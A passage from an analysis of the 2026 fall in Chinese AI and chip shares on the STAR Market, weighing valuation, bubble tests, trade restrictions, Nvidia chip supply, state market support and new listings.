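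ChinaTechNews.com reported that the index traded at more than 80 times forecast profits on 30 June. Since the ratio on past profits was nearly 250, analysts expected profits to roughly triple within a year. Even if they were right, profits would then have had to grow another 2.7-fold to bring the ratio down to 30.

The ratio also fell further than the price did. It dropped by 60 percent and the index by 40 percent, so profits per unit of the index must have risen by about half in the meantime:

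0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5.

Both of Reuters' ratios are rounded, and a change in the index's membership could account for some of this, but profits were evidently not collapsing.

### A definition of a bubble that can fail

Under a strict definition, shares are in a bubble when no plausible growth in profits would give their buyers a normal return, so buying makes sense only if someone else will soon pay more. People often use the word more loosely for any large rise and fall, which leaves no way to argue that a particular one wasn't a bubble.

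Whether share prices were too high can be judged by the growth needed to justify them and by what happens when they fall. If prices fall because companies have lost customers or profits, the earlier prices may have been reasonable bets that went wrong. If they fall while profits are rising as expected, they were probably too high to begin with. The final check has to wait until 2031, when the buyers of June 2026 will have been right if the companies in the index earn 13 times as much as they did in the year before the peak.

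On the evidence so far, the prices of late June fit the definition. They made sense only if a whole group of companies grew 68 percent a year for five years, and they fell while business was good. Cambricon's market value dropped from just over 1 trillion yuan on 30 June to about 586 billion on 23 October, although its revenue for the first nine months had more than doubled.

There are also signs that people were buying to resell. Trading on the STAR Market reached a record 606 billion yuan on 29 June, the day before the peak, according to 华尔街见闻's *创历史新高！科创板成交额突破6000亿元*. According to Goldman Sachs figures in the Reuters analysis, AI shares made up 42 percent of the value of Chinese shares but 57 percent of the trading, so they were changing hands about 1.8 times as fast as the rest. Small investors applied for 8,000 times the shares available to them in Unitree, a robot maker that listed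 in August, though such counts exaggerate how much money people have.

### The explanations traders and analysts gave

Reuters found no obvious trigger for the fall. Traders blamed high prices, tax bills and the threat that the United States or other countries would ban Chinese equipment from data centres.

High prices explain the size of the fall better than its timing, since shares that are too expensive in June were usually too expensive in May. The STAR 50 slipped 2.5 percent on 1 July, and overnight losses in New York then made the fall much steeper. An index of American chip shares fell 6 percent before trading opened in China on 2 July, 金融界 reported, and the STAR 50 lost 7.7 percent that day. But American technology shares recovered, and the Nasdaq set a record in early October. It was only 6 percent below that record at the time of the Reuters analysis.

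The same comparison weakens the case that interest rates caused the fall. China Economic Review's *STOCK MARKET REVIEW* (2026) linked a sharp drop in late September to rising bond yields around the world and to a US-China summit that brought no breakthrough on technology. Higher yields reduce the value of shares whose profits are expected far in the future. If investors want a return of 9 percent a year instead of 8, a profit expected in ten years is worth about 9 percent less to them today. That is much less than 40 percent, and American shares were exposed to the same yields.

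The threatened bans clearly hurt some companies. Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink, which make optical parts that connect chips in data centres, lost roughly 60 percent from their highs as Washington moved towards shutting them out. Both trade on ChiNext, a board of the Shenzhen exchange, not on the STAR Market. Cambricon, Moore Threads and MetaX sell mainly to Chinese customers, so an American ban on Chinese equipment would have little effect on their sales. Moore Threads and MetaX had still lost half their value since July.

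Reuters doesn't explain the tax bills. A tax that took a tenth of company profits would justify a fall of about a tenth in share prices, so taxes are unlikely to have been a main cause unless they forced many investors to sell at once.

Doubts about demand are harder to judge, because investors could be doubting current demand or demand several years from now. Current demand was strong. Tencent's capital spending in the third quarter was more than six times that of a year earlier. The longer-term worry is whether AI will earn enough to sustain such spending. *China's Stock Market Has Lost $2.4 Trillion* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes analysts who cited both this worry and weak spending by Chinese consumers. Rhodium Group's figures give some support to the worry about earnings, since the yearly revenue of Chinese AI models was less than a tenth of the year's spending on equipment and buildings.

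Wang Zhuo, a fund manager in Shanghai, expected chipmakers and AI suppliers to end up in a price war "just like all other Chinese manufacturers". There was little sign of one among chipmakers in 2026. Huawei and CXMT had been raising prices, and Cambricon reported stable margins. But a later price war would matter a great deal at these valuations. If a company priced at 100 times its profit doubles that profit in each of the next two years, it earns 2 percent of its price in the first year and 4 percent in the second. The other 94 percent depends on what happens after 2028, when Bernstein expects Chinese AI chips to be in surplus.

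CXMT is an exception because its shares didn't look expensive. Its first-day value of 3.3 trillion yuan was about 25 times its annualized profit from the first quarter of 2026. It then lost more than a quarter of its value in a month, which a high price-to-earnings ratio can't explain. Investors probably expected memory prices to fall and CXMT's profits to fall with them.

### Whether easier chip supply lowered chipmakers' value

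The fall began on 1 July, a month before the first sizeable batches of H200s reached Chinese companies. These dates give little support to the idea that a better supply of foreign chips made domestic chipmakers less valuable, as it should have if investors had been buying their shares because chips were scarce.

Nvidia's licensed sales did become significant after that. They reached $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, about four-fifths of what Huawei expected to earn from AI chips in an average quarter of 2026. Investors may have guessed that more H200s were arriving, but Nvidia didn't publish the figure until 17 November, after the chipmakers had already lost half their value.

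Share prices in November are stronger evidence. Nvidia said that month that it had stopped shipping, and the United States restricted the rental of foreign chips two days later. Both changes made domestic chips scarcer, yet on 26 November the STAR 50 was about 12 percent lower than in late October. This evidence is imperfect because the new American rules also cut some Chinese designers off from TSMC's factories, and a designer that can't get chips made doesn't gain much from a shortage of them.

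A larger supply of shares may have mattered more. Chipmakers' shares had carried a premium partly because so few chipmakers were listed, and by August investors could also buy shares in CXMT, a far larger company. The evidence is only circumstantial, but this explanation fits the timing better than one based on the H200.

### What the fall settles

Dong Baozhen, a fund manager in Beijing, told Reuters that the market had become "a speculative crazy bull" and that the bubble was now bursting. Dong is very probably right about the prices of May and June. The shares had risen 75 percent in three months to a level that almost no growth in profits could justify, and they lost most of that gain without any obvious bad news.

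The fall in share prices doesn't show that the investment of early 2026 was a mistake. The companies that listed in December and January had sold their shares before the spring rally, and they kept the cash when prices fell. In September, Zhipu's shares were still worth much more than buyers had paid in January. A bubble in share prices can also fund useful things. Investors who bought shares from Zhipu in July lost heavily, but the company kept their money to spend on computing power, so in effect they gave it a large subsidy.

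Some analysts thought prices had fallen far enough. In October Goldman Sachs included CXMT and Innolight among dozens of Chinese AI shares it recommended, and William Bratton of BNP Paribas saw opportunities for careful buyers. An investor who bought the STAR 50 on the day of the Reuters analysis would have been down 12 percent a month later and up 4 percent by 3 December, which is little evidence for or against their view. Huatai Securities, a Chinese broker, was more cautious about technology shares worldwide. It called their valuations relatively low but thought profit forecasts could still come down, according to 中国证券报's *尾盘拉升，400亿龙头股“20CM”涨停* (2026). It advised buying in three stages, the last only after company results in 2027 showed whether AI spending was turning into revenue and cash.

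The index was still expensive in October, at about 100 times past profits. Without growth in profits, it would have had to fall another 70 percent to match the Nasdaq 100's ratio. Neither a further fall nor a recovery would be surprising.

### State support and new listings

On 27 November, Premier Li Qiang chaired a meeting of the State Council, China's cabinet, which promised new measures to steady the stock market. State media reported on the meeting while the market was open, which Baystreet.ca's *China Issues Move Up* called rare. The STAR 50 was up 4.4 percent at midday and closed 15.07 percent higher, its third-largest daily gain ever, according to 中金在线's *科创50创单日历史第三高涨幅 国产算力领涨 以史为鉴后市怎么看？* (2026). Chinese AI chipmakers led the rise. 东方财富网's *井喷，百点长阳！科创50猛拉13%* (2026) reported that Cambricon's shares went back above 1,000 yuan. Biren and Iluvatar CoreX gained more than 20 percent in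 Hong Kong.

Investors were reacting to the prospect of state buying, since companies' profits hadn't changed over the lunch break. This supports Wang's view that policy moves this market, at least for a day. Xinhua's *China's major stock indexes surge, chip shares rally* (2026) reports that the meeting called for a larger role for Central Huijin, a state investment company that buys shares when the market falls, and for more money from insurers and pension funds. During the earlier rally, state-backed investors had sold shares to slow it.

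None of this support pays for chips directly, because Central Huijin's money goes to the shareholders who sell to it. The State Council also wanted listed companies to pay higher dividends and buy back more of their own shares, which would leave them less cash for equipment. The support helps AI companies mainly if it keeps share prices high enough for them to sell new shares on good terms.

The rebound soon slowed. The STAR 50 rose again on 30 November, fell 3.54 percent the next day and was at 1,383.20 on 3 December. 中金在线's *A股午评* (2026) reported that more than 4,900 mainland shares were down at midday on 4 December.

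Companies kept raising money during the first months of the fall in share prices, though Zhipu got much worse terms in September than in July. Hong Hao, chief investment officer of Lotus Asset Management in Hong Kong, predicted in October that the fall in prices would "put a stop" to many companies' plans to list.

In December it was too early to tell whether Hong was right. Zhipu hadn't listed in Shanghai by the end of November, but it had proposed the listing only in June. Kunlunxin's plan to list at a valuation of $50 billion looks more doubtful. If investors now valued it at half that, raising $2 billion would mean selling 8 percent of the company instead of 4. Baidu can wait for a better price, but an unlisted chip designer that needs cash to reserve factory capacity may have to accept a low one.

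The government's two aims also conflict here. New listings raise money for companies, but they also increase the supply of shares, which can lower the prices of existing ones. Chinese regulators slowed listings in August 2023 to support a falling market. Slowing them again would protect people who already own AI shares but hurt companies that still need to raise money.
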